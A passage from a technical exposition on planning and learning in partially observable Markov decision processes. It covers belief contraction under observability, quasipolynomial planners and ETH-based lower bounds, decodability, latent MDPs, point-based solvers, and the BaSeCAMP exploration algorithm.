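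V̂_h(w) = max over a of Σ_o Pr(o | b′(w), a) · [ R(o) + V̂_{h+1}(w′) ]

Here w′ is the window after dropping the oldest action and observation and adding a and o. The reward R(o) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the observation. The policy looks up its current window and plays the action that achieved the maximum.

This is the exact Bellman equation on (OA)^(h−1) entries when it uses full histories, and an approximation on at most (OA)^L entries per step when it uses windows.

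Suppose the approximate and true beliefs are within δ on average, at every step and under every policy. A wrong belief makes the planner mispredict the next observation. The remaining reward is at most H − h, so one step of misprediction changes the value by at most (H − h)·δ on average. Summing over all steps gives at most δH², which bounds how far the table's value can fall below the true optimum. The policy's real value can fall short of the table's value by another δH² for the same reason. The total loss is at most 2δH², so δ = ε/(2H²) is enough for an ε-suboptimal policy.

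The argument needs contraction under every policy because the induction compares the table with policies that follow one rule up to step h and a different one afterwards. A contraction result based on well-behaved transitions would have to assume that they are well-behaved under every policy, whereas here contraction follows from the sensor alone.

The small δ is cheap because the window depends only on its logarithm. With the two contraction theorems, the planner's running times are

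H · (OA)^(C·log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)  and  H · (OA)^(C′·log²(SH/ε)/γ²)

for constants C and C′. For fixed γ, both are quasipolynomial. If S, A, O, H and 1/ε are all about n, the first is roughly n^(log n) and the second n^(log² n), with constants in the exponents. Leaving the constants aside, the second is better only when 1/γ² is larger than log(SH/ε), which means a poor sensor.

The resulting policy is a table of quasipolynomial size. Near-optimal policies for general POMDPs have no descriptions that short unless the exponential hierarchy collapses, so observability affects how compactly a near-optimal policy can be stored as well as how quickly it can be computed.

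The theorem has a further shortcoming for OOM-UCB and OMLE, the two algorithms with optimistic oracles. Their guarantees require only that α not be too small, and γ can be as small as α/√S even when α is a constant. Then 1/γ² is of order S, and the planner's running time is exponential in S. Dobson and colleagues asked whether a better proof could avoid this, and found that contraction itself can be slow.

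Their example has two groups of n states each. The state moves at random within its group and never leaves it. Half the time, the sensor gives a strong clue about where in the group the state is, but no clue about which group. The other half, it shows one of two symbols, with odds that depend slightly on the group. With n = 1,000, the odds are 50.8 to 49.2 in one group and the reverse in the other. An agent that starts unsure of the group needs about 22,000 readings to identify it with 95% confidence, and this number grows in proportion to n. Yet the analogue of α for differences between beliefs stays above 0.069 however large n is. Dobson and colleagues avoid the problem with a planner that doesn't need the agent to forget its starting belief, under a condition called ρ-decodability.

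### What the constants amount to

The short statement of the contraction theorem gives a rate of (1 − γ⁴) per step, which for the machine would be a fall of 24% per step. For an episode of 20 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, aiming to come within 10% of the largest possible total makes δ equal to 0.0025, and a window of about 25 steps would be enough. That window is longer than the episode, but it would look short for an episode of 1,000 steps.

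Golowich and colleagues prove a rate of (1 − γ⁴/2^40). For the machine, this is a fall of about 2 × 10^−13 per step, and the guaranteed window for the same target is about 4 × 10^13 steps. Most of the 2^40 comes from a threshold of 1/256 that separates cases in the proof and is later raised to the fourth power. The square-root argument has a constant of 2^14 and gives a window of about 1.9 million steps.

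When the window is longer than the episode, the planner uses the whole history and takes exponential time, as before. With a target of 10% of the largest possible reward, the machine's episodes would need about 15 million steps before the square-root window became shorter than the episode, and about 1.7 × 10^14 steps before the 2-Rényi window did. Even then, the planner's table would have 6^L entries, where L is in the millions or more.

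Contraction in the inspection example is much faster than the proof guarantees. The square root of the divergence fell by 29% per reading, while the proof guarantees only 0.003%, about 10,000 times less. The guarantee for the 2-Rényi potential is more than 100 million times smaller still. Even at the observed rate, this would not be a practical planner for the machine. If the gap shrank by 29% per step, an episode of 1,000 steps would need a window of about 30 steps under the error analysis above, and 6^30 is about 2 × 10^23.

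Dobson and colleagues give a window with no hidden constant, (2/ρ)·log(4H²/ε), where ρ is 0.85 for the machine. For a 1,000-step episode and the same 10% target, the window is 25 steps. This is the first window in this line of work shorter than a realistic episode, but their planner stores a decoded guess of the state with each observation, so there are up to 12^25 (about 10^27) windows. A grid of 101 beliefs solves the machine in an instant. The quasipolynomial planners are for problems with too many states for a grid, where they show that planning is not exponentially hard. I don't expect anyone to run them as written.

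### Why polynomial time is out of reach

The remaining question is whether a cleverer planner could bring quasipolynomial time down to polynomial. Golowich and colleagues proved that, under ETH, no planner for γ-observable POMDPs can always find an epsilon-suboptimal policy in time

(SAHO)^(o(log(SAHO/ε)/γ))

The proof is another reduction from 3SAT. In the formula game where the sensor shows the state half the time, a near-optimal planner can ignore the runs in which the state never appears, because they are exponentially rare.

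A designer can make these runs more common by letting the agent set many variables with a single action. If one action set all 100 variables, the agent would act blind half the time, but it would have 2^100 actions to choose from, and the tables would be too large to write down. The compromise is to divide the n variables into √n blocks of √n variables each. A simple version of the game then goes like this:

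1. The world picks one of the m clauses at random and hides it.
2. The agent goes through the blocks in order. Each action assigns values to a whole block, so there are 2^√n actions. Before each action, the sensor shows the state with probability 1/2 and otherwise shows nothing.
3. If the hidden clause is still not satisfied after the last block, the world moves to a "failed" state and stays there. Otherwise a new trial begins with a new clause.
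4. After 3m·2^√n trials, the agent earns 1 if the world has never failed.

The sensor satisfies the condition with γ = 1/2 at every step. If the formula is satisfiable, an agent that plays a satisfying assignment in every trial earns 1. If it is not, each trial goes by without a single glimpse of the state with probability 2^−√n. In such a trial the agent has committed to one assignment for all clauses, and it fails with probability at least 1/m. Over all trials, the probability of never failing is at most

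(1 − 2^−√n / m)^(3m·2^√n) ≤ e^−3 ≈ 0.05

The best value is therefore either 1 or at most 0.05. In the first case, a planner with an error of 0.1 would have to return a policy worth at least 0.9, so simulating the returned policy a few dozen times would show which case holds.

For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the game has about 400 states, 1,024 actions and 1.2 million trials of ten steps each. The agent gets through about one trial in a thousand blind, which is often enough over a million trials to decide the outcome.

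The POMDP has size N = 2^Θ(√n). A planner that ran in time N^(o(log N)) would decide 3SAT in time 2^(o(n)), which ETH rules out. Any other division of the variables makes the POMDP larger, because fewer blocks mean more actions and more blocks mean more trials.

The γ in the exponent comes from the same game. If the sensor shows the state only with probability γ, trials can be longer before a glimpse becomes likely. The best number of blocks is then about √(n/γ), which makes log N about √(γn). Equivalently, n is about (log N)²/γ, so time 2^n for 3SAT corresponds to time N^(log N/γ) for planning.

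For constant γ, the upper and lower bounds match up to constants in the exponent, but for small γ they don't. The exponent contains 1/γ in the lower bound and 1/γ⁴, or 1/γ² with an extra logarithm, in the upper bounds. A planner that relies on contraction can't get below 1/γ², since beliefs may take that long to converge, but another kind of planner might.

The reduction links the two problems even if ETH is false, as OpenAI announced in October 2026. If 3SAT takes time 2^(n^c) for some c between 1/2 and 1, then near-optimal planning with γ = 1/2 takes time of about N^((log N)^(2c−1)), again up to constants, which is still more than polynomial. For c = 0.9, the exponent is (log N)^0.8.

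## Which other conditions make planning tractable?

γ-observability compares every pair of beliefs, which is a lot to ask of a sensor. Weak observability compares only pairs of single states: the observation distributions of any two states must be at least γ apart. Golowich and colleagues proved that this is not enough, because near-optimal planning can still take time exponential in a power of the problem's size.

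### When states look different but beliefs do not

Their proof reuses the formula game, in which the world hides a random clause and the agent sets one variable per step. The agent can now see the step number and whether it has already satisfied the clause. Seeing that the clause is satisfied doesn't help, because the reward is then guaranteed. Only the settings the agent chooses while the clause is unsatisfied matter, and these form a single assignment that is the same for every clause.

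The rest of the observation has to distinguish the states without giving away the clause. Each clause therefore gets two hidden copies, and the world picks one of the two at random at every step. With three clauses, four symbols are enough:

| Hidden clause | Symbols shown by one copy | Symbols shown by the other copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or C | B or D |
| 2 | A or B | C or D |
| 3 | A or D | B or C |

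Each copy shows its two symbols with equal probability. Copies of the same clause share no symbols, and copies of different clauses share exactly one, so the observation distributions of any two states are at distance at least 1, where the maximum is 2. But for every clause, an agent that doesn't know the copy expects all four symbols equally often, so the symbols carry no information about the clause, and γ is 0.

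For m clauses, the pattern comes from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in half their places. One row is all +1s. Every other row splits the symbols into two equal halves, one for each copy of a clause, so m + 1 symbols are enough for m clauses. Golowich and colleagues leave the random choice of copy at each step implicit, but the proof depends on it. If the copy stayed the same, seeing A and then C would identify clause 1.

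As in the blind game, an unsatisfiable formula lowers the best value by at least 1/m, so a planner with error below 1/(2m) would solve 3SAT. Let N = SAOH/ε. A formula with n variables has at most on the order of n³ clauses, so N is at most about n^12. Under ETH, no planner for weakly observable POMDPs can run in time 2^(N^c) for any c below 1/12. Even without ETH, planning takes time about 2^(N^(a/12)) if 3SAT takes time 2^(n^a) for some a > 0. Repeating the game with fresh clauses would widen the 1/m gap to a constant, so allowing a larger error doesn't make planning tractable either.

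### Guessing the state right some of the time

A condition on single states can work if it asks for more. Dobson and colleagues use one based on guessing. A decoder is a rule, possibly a random one, that turns the current observation into a guess at the current state. A sensor is ρ-decodable if some decoder guesses correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. The guess may usually be wrong, and the agent doesn't find out when it is right. (Exact window decodability is a different condition, under which the last few actions and observations determine the state with certainty.)

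For the machine, the decoder that answers "broken" to an alarm and "healthy" to silence is right with probability 0.85 in either state. No decoder can do better in both states, because each of the two observations adds at most 0.85 to the sum of the two success probabilities. The sum is then at most 1.7, so at least one of the two is at most 0.85. The machine's ρ is therefore 0.85.

A cruder version of this sum limits ρ for any sensor. Let D(s | o) be the probability that the decoder answers s when it receives o. Then

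S·ρ ≤ Σ_s Σ_o Z(o | s) · D(s | o) ≤ Σ_o Σ_s D(s | o) = O

because Z(o | s) is at most 1 and the decoder's answers to each observation have total probability 1. Hence ρ ≤ O/S. A POMDP with three times as many states as observations can still have a ρ of up to 1/3, whereas γ-observability fails as soon as there are more states than observations. With 1,000 times as many states, ρ is at most 0.001. A decoder that ignores the sensor and guesses at random already achieves 1/S, so the condition helps only when ρ is much larger than that.

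Computing ρ is easy, while the best γ is NP-hard to compute. The inequalities that define a good decoder are linear in the numbers D(s | o), so a linear programme finds the best decoder and its ρ in polynomial time. The two constants can be very different:

| Sensor | γ | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| One machine with an 85% accurate alarm | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 states, shown correctly half the time and at random otherwise | 0.5 | 0.50 |
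| Ten machines, each with its own 85% accurate alarm | 0.028 | 0.20 |
| Random edges of two triangles joined by one edge | 0.048 | at least 0.29 |
| Two groups of 1,000 states that the sensor barely tells apart | at most 0.008 | 0.25 |
| The paired clauses above, with m clauses | 0 | 1/m |

For the ten machines, the decoder treats all ten alarms as correct, and they are all correct with probability 0.85^10 ≈ 0.20. For the paired clauses, the decoder must choose among m states that fit each symbol equally well, so ρ falls towards 0 as the formula grows. A planner that relies on decodability is therefore slow on these games, as the hardness result implies.

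### Planning when some recent guess was right

If the agent knew which guesses were right, each of them would be as good as a glimpse of the state in a revealing POMDP. Dobson and colleagues get nearly the same benefit without that knowledge:

1. Attach the decoder's guess to every observation. This adds no information about the state, since the decoder sees only the observation.
2. Describe the sensor as if it tossed a hidden coin at every step, with heads having probability ρ/2. On heads the guess is certain to be right. On tails the sensor follows whatever distribution makes the overall probabilities come out as before. Such a distribution exists because the guess is right with probability at least ρ in every state.
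3. Remember the last L steps, together with a list of weights. The weight w_q is the agent's probability that the latest heads came q steps ago. One more weight covers the case of no heads since the start.

The agent's belief is then an average over the possible times of the latest heads:

b(s) = Σ_q w_q · φ_q(s)

Here φ_q is the belief obtained by treating the guess made q steps ago as certain and updating it on everything since, using the sensor's behaviour for tails.

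In the machine example, the machine starts healthy, runs once and sets off the alarm. The coin has probability 0.425 of heads. If it came up heads, the machine is certainly broken. If it came up tails, the alarm is weaker evidence than usual, and the belief in a fault is 0.239. Because heads requires a fault, the alarm lowers the probability of heads to 0.193. The weighted average of the two beliefs is 0.193 × 1 + 0.807 × 0.239 ≈ 0.39, the same belief that Bayes' rule gave directly.

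After each new action and observation, the agent moves every weight along by one step and rescales it by how well that case predicted the observation. The update uses only the old weights and the window, so the agent never needs to revisit earlier history.

A window of L = (2/ρ)·log(4H²/ε) steps is long enough. The chance of L tails in a row somewhere in the episode is then so small that the planner can ignore what happens afterwards, at a cost of at most ε/4. The weights can take any value between 0 and 1, so the planner rounds them to a grid, which costs at most another ε/4. It then fills in a table by the usual backward calculation, with one entry for each window and each grid point. Its running time is polynomial in the input size times

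(C₁·AOSH/ε)^(C₂·log(C₃·H/ε)/ρ)

for constants C₁, C₂ and C₃. For fixed ρ this is quasipolynomial, and under ETH nothing much faster is possible, because the earlier lower bound for γ = 1/2 also covers these POMDPs.

The argument doesn't require the agent to forget its starting belief, which matters for the two groups of 1,000 states, where forgetting is slow. In an episode of 1,000 steps with a target of 10% of the largest possible reward, the planner's window is only 85 steps, but the weights preserve evidence about the group. Some recent guesses name a state in the first group and others a state in the second, and the weights reflect how likely each guess is to have been right, given everything the agent has seen.

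The weights also make the planner's table enormous. For the machine with the same episode and target, the grid has about 10^140 points for each possible window.

Dobson and colleagues disclose that ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a narrower case, which they recognised as an instance of decodability and then simplified.

### What decodability adds to observability

γ-observability implies ρ ≥ γ²/9. To prove this, Dobson and colleagues build a score for each state out of the observation, chosen so that the true state's score averages 1 and every other state's score averages 0. The decoder then picks each state with probability proportional to its squared score. For the machine, an alarm gives "broken" a score of 1.21 and "healthy" a score of −0.21, so the decoder answers "broken" 97% of the time. It is right with probability 0.83, close to the best possible 0.85. The general bound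 of γ²/9 gives only 0.054.

When S, A, O, H and 1/ε are all about n, this yields a planner for γ-observable POMDPs that runs in time n^(C·log n/γ²). The two planners based on forgetting have exponents of order log n/γ⁴ and log² n/γ², so the new exponent has the better dependence on both n and γ. The exponent in the lower bound scales with 1/γ, so a gap remains. The older method is still faster for very long episodes because, with everything except H fixed, its running time is polynomial in H, while the new planner's grows like H^(log H).

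The same construction gives ρ ≥ α²/6 if the sensor satisfies the condition with Euclidean distances, known as L2-observability. This follows from the α-weakly revealing assumption of OOM-UCB and OMLE. Decodability avoids the lossy conversion of α into γ, so planning in any one POMDP from the confidence set takes quasipolynomial time when α is constant and there are no more states than observations. This time bound doesn't cover the optimistic oracle's search over the set.

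Decodability also covers a condition that Burago and colleagues introduced in 1996, that each observation is compatible with at most m states. A decoder that picks one of those states at random has ρ ≥ 1/m. For a fixed m, Burago's condition gives a faster algorithm, because every belief after an observation is spread over at most m states and a grid of such beliefs has polynomial size. But Golowich and colleagues point out that the condition is fragile. If a camera returns a blank picture 1% of the time, the blank is compatible with every state and the condition fails, whereas a ρ of 1/m falls only to 0.99/m.

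### Conditions on how the state moves

All of these conditions concern the sensor. Another line of work gets short memory from transitions that mix.

Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, measure mixing by an overlap known as the Dobrushin coefficient. Take two states and compare their probabilities for each possible next state. Add up the smaller of the two numbers each time, and then take the lowest such sum over all pairs of states and all actions. Call this κ_T, and let κ_Z be the same quantity for the observation probabilities. Beliefs forget their starting point exponentially fast if

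(1 − κ_T) · (2 − κ_Z) < 1

The first factor is the largest fraction of the distance between two beliefs that can remain after a transition. The second is the largest factor by which an observation can increase that distance on average.

The machine fails this test. Inspecting it has an overlap of 0, so κ_T = 0, and the sensor has κ_Z = 0.3, which makes the product 1.7. Beliefs about the machine still contract quickly because the alarm is informative, but the test leaves out this benefit. A more accurate sensor even raises the product, because it lowers κ_Z.

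Suppose instead that a supervisor replaces the machine with a random one from a warehouse with probability 0.6 at every step, whatever the operator does. Then κ_T is at least 0.6, and the product is at most 0.4 × 1.7 = 0.68. For an episode of 1,000 steps and the usual 10% target, a window of 28 steps would be enough. The product is below 1 for any process with κ_T above 1/2, even if its sensor gives no information.

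Later papers refine this picture without removing the need for mixing or something like it:

- *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) shows that if the transitions mix under every action, a window of order log(1/ε) is enough, and the state space need not be finite.
- *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces* (2024) treats continuous observations and separates the error from rounding them from the error due to a short memory.
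- *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) allows for a slightly wrong model, whose errors enter again at every step. This needs a stricter condition. In an example with κ_T = 0.71 and κ_Z = 0.32, its contraction factor is 0.88, where the formula above gives 0.49.
- Kim (2026), in *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control*, assumes forgetting directly, and only for policies that keep the system stable. In tests on linear systems with Gaussian noise, the error from a truncated history fell roughly exponentially with its length.

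These results mostly help with systems that are already noisy.

At the other extreme, if transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the agent can work out the state from its own actions, and planning is as easy as in an MDP. A single random draw at the start, such as the choice of hidden clause in the blind formula game, is enough to make planning NP-hard again.

### A hidden context that never changes

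In a latent MDP, the agent sees the state but doesn't know which of L possible MDPs it is in. The MDP is drawn at random at the start of the episode and stays the same throughout. In *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot that crosses a city without a weather sensor, where the weather affects how it moves. A doctor who treats patients of several unknown types faces the same problem.

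As a POMDP, this model has S·L states and only S observations, so ρ can't exceed 1/L. This doesn't matter if L is small, since the belief is a list of L probabilities and a grid can cover it. With two MDPs, as Golowich and colleagues note, the belief is a single number. With many MDPs, exact planning is PSPACE-hard. Part of the reason is that the formula game is a latent MDP. Its context is the clause, and its visible state is the step number and whether the clause is satisfied.

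The remedy is to require that the contexts behave differently. A latent MDP is δ-strongly separated if, in every state and for every action, any two of its MDPs give the next state distributions that differ by at least δ in total variation, which is half the sum of absolute differences. Every step then provides evidence about the context, whatever the agent does. After W steps, the most likely context is wrong with probability at most

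L · exp(−δ²(W − 1)/2)

With 10 contexts, δ = 0.5 and an error probability of 1%, W is 57. The planner prepares a response to every history of the first W steps. After that, it identifies the most likely MDP and follows the optimal policy for it, which takes little computation. Its total time is about

(SA)^(2·log(L/ε)/δ²)

times a polynomial, with total rewards of at most 1. The method also works if the contexts separate only under an optimal policy.

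Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues show that there is little room for improvement. Even for separated contexts, no planner can run in time polynomial in L, S, A, H, 1/ε and 1/δ unless P = NP. Under ETH, no planner can run in time A^(o(log(1/ε)/δ²)). Longer episodes make it easier to learn an unknown latent MDP but not to plan in one, because the planner must still choose actions for the steps before the context is clear.

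Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, study the same model without a time limit, for goals that depend on what happens infinitely often, such as returning to a safe state again and again. Nearly all questions about such goals are undecidable for general POMDPs. They show that when the hidden environment is fixed, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of success to any precision, using polynomial memory if the input probabilities are written in unary and exponential memory otherwise.

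They attribute this to uncertainty about the environment never growing, which is true only on average. In their example, a player draws cards from a deck in which one of two card types is twice as common as the other. The player starts with a 3/4 belief that type 2 is the common one. Drawing a type 2 card raises this to 6/7, and drawing a type 1 card lowers it to 3/5, which leaves the player less sure. The expected entropy after one draw is still lower, at 0.75 bits compared with 0.81 before it. The algorithm uses this by removing an environment once its probability is close to 0, then solving the smaller problem that remains.

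### How practical solvers work

Engineers solve many POMDPs that meet none of these conditions with useful constants. One family of solvers computes a policy in advance by working only on selected beliefs.

This is possible because the optimal value, as a function of the belief, is the maximum of a set of linear functions, one for each plan worth considering. Solvers store each function as a list of its values in each state, called an α-vector. (This α is unrelated to the α of weakly revealing POMDPs.) In the machine example with two steps left, the plan "inspect, then run if the sensor is silent" is worth 0.85 on average if the machine is healthy and −0.45 if it is broken, so at belief b it is worth 0.85 − 1.30b. A solver that finds this plan at b = 0.39 can use the same formula to get the plan's value at every other belief. Calculations at three beliefs, 0, 0.39 and 0.82, produce the functions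 1.72 − 5.17b, 0.85 − 1.30b and 0.20, and their maximum is the exact optimal value for all beliefs.

*Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) describes point-based value iteration, a method for larger problems. It samples beliefs that the agent can reach from its known starting belief and computes the best plan only at those points. Using every reachable belief would guarantee an optimal policy, but there can be far too many, so the method depends heavily on which points it samples.

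SARSOP, a later solver of this type, concentrates on beliefs that a good policy would reach and keeps upper and lower bounds on the optimal value. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses SARSOP as a near-optimal baseline for maintenance problems, and adds one step of lookahead because SARSOP's plans may be poor at beliefs it hasn't explored.

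The other family plans during execution. POMCP, the best-known example, represents its belief by particles. Before each action, it uses tree search to simulate many futures from these particles and averages the rewards. It needs only a simulator and can work with state spaces far too large to store in tables.

However, the averages are noisy. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) attributes the large number of simulations needed for long-horizon planning with high-dimensional beliefs to this variance. Rare rewards are an even bigger problem. In the combination lock, random simulations would almost never reach the reward, although planning there is trivial.

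Recent work has sped up the simulations. *VOiLA* (2026) describes a planner called VOPP that replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth formula. VOPP then only has to estimate an expected total reward, which a graphics processor can do by running many simulations at once.

### Why some benchmarks are easy

In 2003, Tag was among the largest POMDPs anyone had tried to solve. In this problem, a robot chases a target around a grid of 29 cells and sees the target only when they are in the same cell. The problem has 870 states, so a belief is a list of 870 probabilities. In 2005, a point-based solver found a good policy for Tag in under a minute.

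In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007) looked for the reason. Their own solver brought the solving time below 5 seconds. They found that the reachable beliefs span at least 860 dimensions, which ruled out their first idea that these beliefs might fill only a few. They instead proposed the covering number, the number of balls of a given radius r needed to cover all reachable beliefs.

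They proved that a planner can approximate the optimal value in time polynomial in this number, for problems with discounted rewards and a fixed number of states, actions and observations. The algorithm searches forward through possible beliefs. When it reaches a belief within r of one it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses that value. The number of evaluations then depends on how many clearly different beliefs there are, not on how many histories lead to them.

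In Tag, the robot always knows its own position, so each reachable belief has at most about 30 non-zero entries out of 870, and the covering number is at most 30·(30/r)^30. It also helps if a robot's moves have the same effect in any order. On a large open grid where this holds, 20 moves in four directions give about 10^12 sequences but only 1,771 combinations, so a robot without observations can reach at most 1,771 beliefs after those moves.

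The theory explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an error of 10% of the largest possible total reward, r is about 0.0013, and the bound for Tag is about 10^132 balls. The same calculation without visible positions gives more than 10^5,000, but even the smaller bound is far too large to explain a running time of 5 seconds. The solver must have needed only a tiny part of the reachable beliefs.

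Hsu and colleagues therefore asked whether planning becomes tractable when the beliefs reached by an optimal policy have a small covering number, and found that approximating the optimal value is still NP-hard. In their proof, a searcher looks for a hidden target in a graph, and the best tour has a high value exactly when the graph has a cycle that visits every point once. An optimal searcher passes through only a few beliefs, but finding them requires finding the cycle. Given a good set of points that covers those beliefs, planning takes polynomial time.

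Point-based solvers have to choose such a set heuristically, with no guarantee in advance that the choice is good. With a solver like SARSOP, the result can at least be checked afterwards. If the solver's upper and lower bounds are within ε of each other, its policy is ε-suboptimal for that POMDP, even if the POMDP satisfies none of the conditions above. A learning algorithm could accept such a policy from a planning oracle, but if the bounds stay far apart, it has no such guarantee, and there is no way to predict how long closing the gap would take.

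## Can a near-optimal policy be learned without any oracle?

A learner can find a near-optimal policy without an oracle if the POMDP is γ-observable, but the guarantee then requires far more episodes. Golowich and colleagues obtained this result by turning their quasipolynomial-time planner into a learner. The planner works on the window process, an MDP whose state is the last L actions and observations, and calculates that MDP's transition probabilities from the POMDP's tables. A learner doesn't have the tables, so it has to estimate the probabilities from episodes.

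### Estimating the window process

The learner needs the probability of each possible next observation for every window and action. It could estimate these probabilities by running episodes and counting which observations follow, but the counts depend on how the agent arrived at the window.

Suppose an operator always repairs the machine, then inspects it five times, and the alarm sounds every time. The machine is healthy, so all five alarms are false, and a sixth inspection will set off the alarm with probability 0.15. An operator with the same window who began the inspections with a 50% belief in a fault would now be almost certain of one and expect another alarm with probability 0.85. A learner that collected all its data from freshly repaired machines would estimate 0.15 for both operators, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

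But the data don't need exactly the right mix of states at the start of the window. If 1% of the machines had been broken when the inspections began, the estimate would already be about 0.84. In general, every state that matters must have probability at least some φ at the start of the window, and L has to grow roughly in proportion to log(1/φ). The learner can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, since they hardly affect the value of any policy.

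The estimation is simple given suitable exploration policies. For each step h, the learner follows an exploration policy until step h−L, then plays L+1 random actions and records the next observation. The actions have to be random because an exploration policy may react to what happened before the window. If the operator inspected only after earlier alarms, an inspection at the start of the window would itself be evidence of a fault, and the counts would reflect that. But random actions require many episodes. With three actions and a ten-step window, a given sequence of 11 actions comes up once in 177,147 episodes on average.

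### Covering states that the learner cannot see

A policy cover is a set of policies that together reach every reachable state. In an MDP, the learner sees which states it has reached and can look for ways to reach the others, but in a POMDP it sees only observations, which may not reveal the state.

Golowich and colleagues point out that a learner can't be sure it has explored every state just by finding policies that between them produce every observation. A single state may produce all observations with equal probability, so an agent that never left it would soon see them all. The learner also can't simply recover the distribution over states from the distribution over observations by undoing the effect of the emission matrix Z, because it doesn't know Z, and in general the data don't determine it.

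Their solution works with whole distributions of observations. Each policy produces some distribution over the observation at step h−L, which is a point with O coordinates. Let X be the set of all the points that policies can produce. A barycentric spanner of X is a group of O points from X such that every point x in X is a combination

x = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_O·x_O

with all the coefficients between −1 and 1. In a 2-approximate spanner they lie between −2 and 2.

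The machine gives a two-dimensional example, since its sensor has two readings. Suppose it starts healthy and the operator takes ten actions. If the probability of a fault is then f, the sensor sounds an alarm with probability 0.15 + 0.7f and stays silent with probability 0.85 − 0.7f. If the operator's last action is a repair, f is 0. If the operator runs the machine every time, f is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. All other policies give values of f between these two, so X is the line segment from (0.15, 0.85) to (0.61, 0.39).

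The two ends of the segment form a barycentric spanner, because every point between them is a weighted average of the two. The policies "repair last" and "repair, then run once" would be a bad choice because their points, (0.15, 0.85) and (0.22, 0.78), are so close together that the far end of the segment is −5.5 times the first plus 6.5 times the second.

A good spanner also gives good exploration. An operator who chooses between the two ends by coin toss finds a broken machine with probability 0.33, half the maximum. With the bad pair, the probability is 0.05, a thirteenth of the maximum.

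The same holds for any number of states. Suppose some policy reaches state s with probability q. Its observation distribution is a combination of the spanner's points with coefficients between −2 and 2. Undoing the effect of Z on both sides gives the same combination of state distributions:

q = c₁d₁(s) + c₂d₂(s) + … + c_O·d_O(s)

where d_i(s) is the probability that the i-th spanning policy reaches s. At least one of the O terms is q/O or more, so at least one d_i(s) is q/(2O) or more. A mixture that picks one of the O policies at random therefore reaches s with probability at least q/(2O²). The matrix Z appears in this argument but not in the algorithm, so the learner covers the states without ever working out what they are. Golowich and colleagues prove a bound of q/(4O²), because their learner has only an estimated model, and the state probabilities that the model implies can be slightly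 negative.

### Finding a spanner by dynamic programming

If X spans all O dimensions, any O points of X with the largest possible determinant form a spanner. Awerbuch and Kleinberg's method finds an approximate spanner by starting from O independent points of X and swapping one for another point of X as long as a swap more than doubles the determinant. When no such swap exists, every point of X is a linear combination of the chosen points with coefficients at most 2 in size, because each coefficient equals the determinant after a swap divided by the determinant before it.

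The determinant is linear in each point, so finding the best swap means maximising a linear function Σ r(o)·x(o) over X. This is an ordinary planning problem in which the agent receives reward r(o) for observation o at step h−L and no reward at other steps. In the window process, dynamic programming solves it in time proportional to the number of windows times H·O, up to logarithmic factors. In the machine example, a reward of 1 for an alarm after ten actions gives the policy "always run", and a reward of 1 for silence gives "repair last".

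This short program acts as the oracle that Awerbuch and Kleinberg's method needs, and computing the whole spanner takes on the order of O² log O calls to it.

### BaSeCAMP, line by line

To find spanning policies for step h−L, the learner needs a good model of the window process up to that step, but to estimate that model it needs policies that already cover the hidden states. If it builds the model one step at a time, a small error in the model may cause the spanning policies to miss states that are hard to reach. The next step's estimates then become worse, and the errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

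BaSeCAMP ("barycentric spanner policy cover with approximate MDP") avoids this by rebuilding the whole model many times, so later rounds can correct early steps. It runs K = 2HS rounds, which is 80 for the machine with 20 steps.

1. **Start (line 2).** Choose an arbitrary exploration policy for each step h.
2. **Mix (line 4).** For each h, form a cover policy. At the start of an episode it picks one of the exploration policies for h from all rounds so far, at random, and follows it.
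3. **Build a model (line 5).** For each h, run N₀ episodes that follow the cover policy until step h−L and then play random actions. If a window and action have occurred at least N₁ times, use the frequencies of the next observation as the model's probabilities, and copy the reward. Otherwise let the model move to an artificial "sink" observation, which lasts for the rest of the episode and earns nothing.
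4. **Explore (line 6).** For each h, find policies whose observation distributions at step h−L form a 2-approximate spanner in the model, and mix them equally. If h is at most L, the window contains the whole history and any policy will do.
5. **Share (line 7).** Make the new exploration policy for step h an equal mixture of the spanner mixtures for step h and all later steps. Then begin the next round at line 4.
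6. **Choose (lines 9 to 13).** After the last round, compute the optimal policy of every round's model by dynamic programming. Run each of these policies for 100·H²·log(K/p)/ε² episodes, where p is the permitted probability of failure, and return the one with the highest average reward.

For the machine, the final test takes about 90,000 episodes per policy if the target is 10% of the largest possible reward and p is 1%. The learner can't skip the test because it has no direct way to tell which rounds produced a good model, since that depends on which hidden states the cover policies reached.

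### Why the rounds run out of surprises

A state is underexplored at a given step if the round's cover policy reaches it at that step with probability below a small threshold. By the progress lemma, in every round either no policy reaches an underexplored state with more than a small probability δ, or the new exploration policies reach at least one such state often enough that it is never underexplored again.

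There are only HS state-step pairs, so at most HS of the 2HS rounds can make such a discovery. In the other rounds, no policy is likely to reach a state that the cover policies miss. The model then predicts the value of every policy accurately, so its optimal policy is near-optimal in the POMDP. The final test finds this policy or one about as good.

The lemma is the hard part of the proof. Suppose some policy π reaches an underexplored state s with probability above δ. The spanner can lead the learner to s only if the model also assigns a reasonable probability to π reaching s, but the model may be badly wrong because it was estimated from data that missed some states.

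Golowich and colleagues therefore compare the model with a truncated POMDP, an imaginary copy of the real one that goes to a sink whenever it would enter an underexplored state. Every window in it begins in a state that the data cover well, so belief contraction applies. They show that, if rewards in the truncated POMDP are never negative, a policy's value in the model can't be much lower than its value in the truncated POMDP. Taking the reward to be the probability of being in s at the earliest step where the cover fails, they conclude that π reaches s in the model with probability at least δ/2. The spanner mixture then reaches s in the model with probability at least δ/(8O²).

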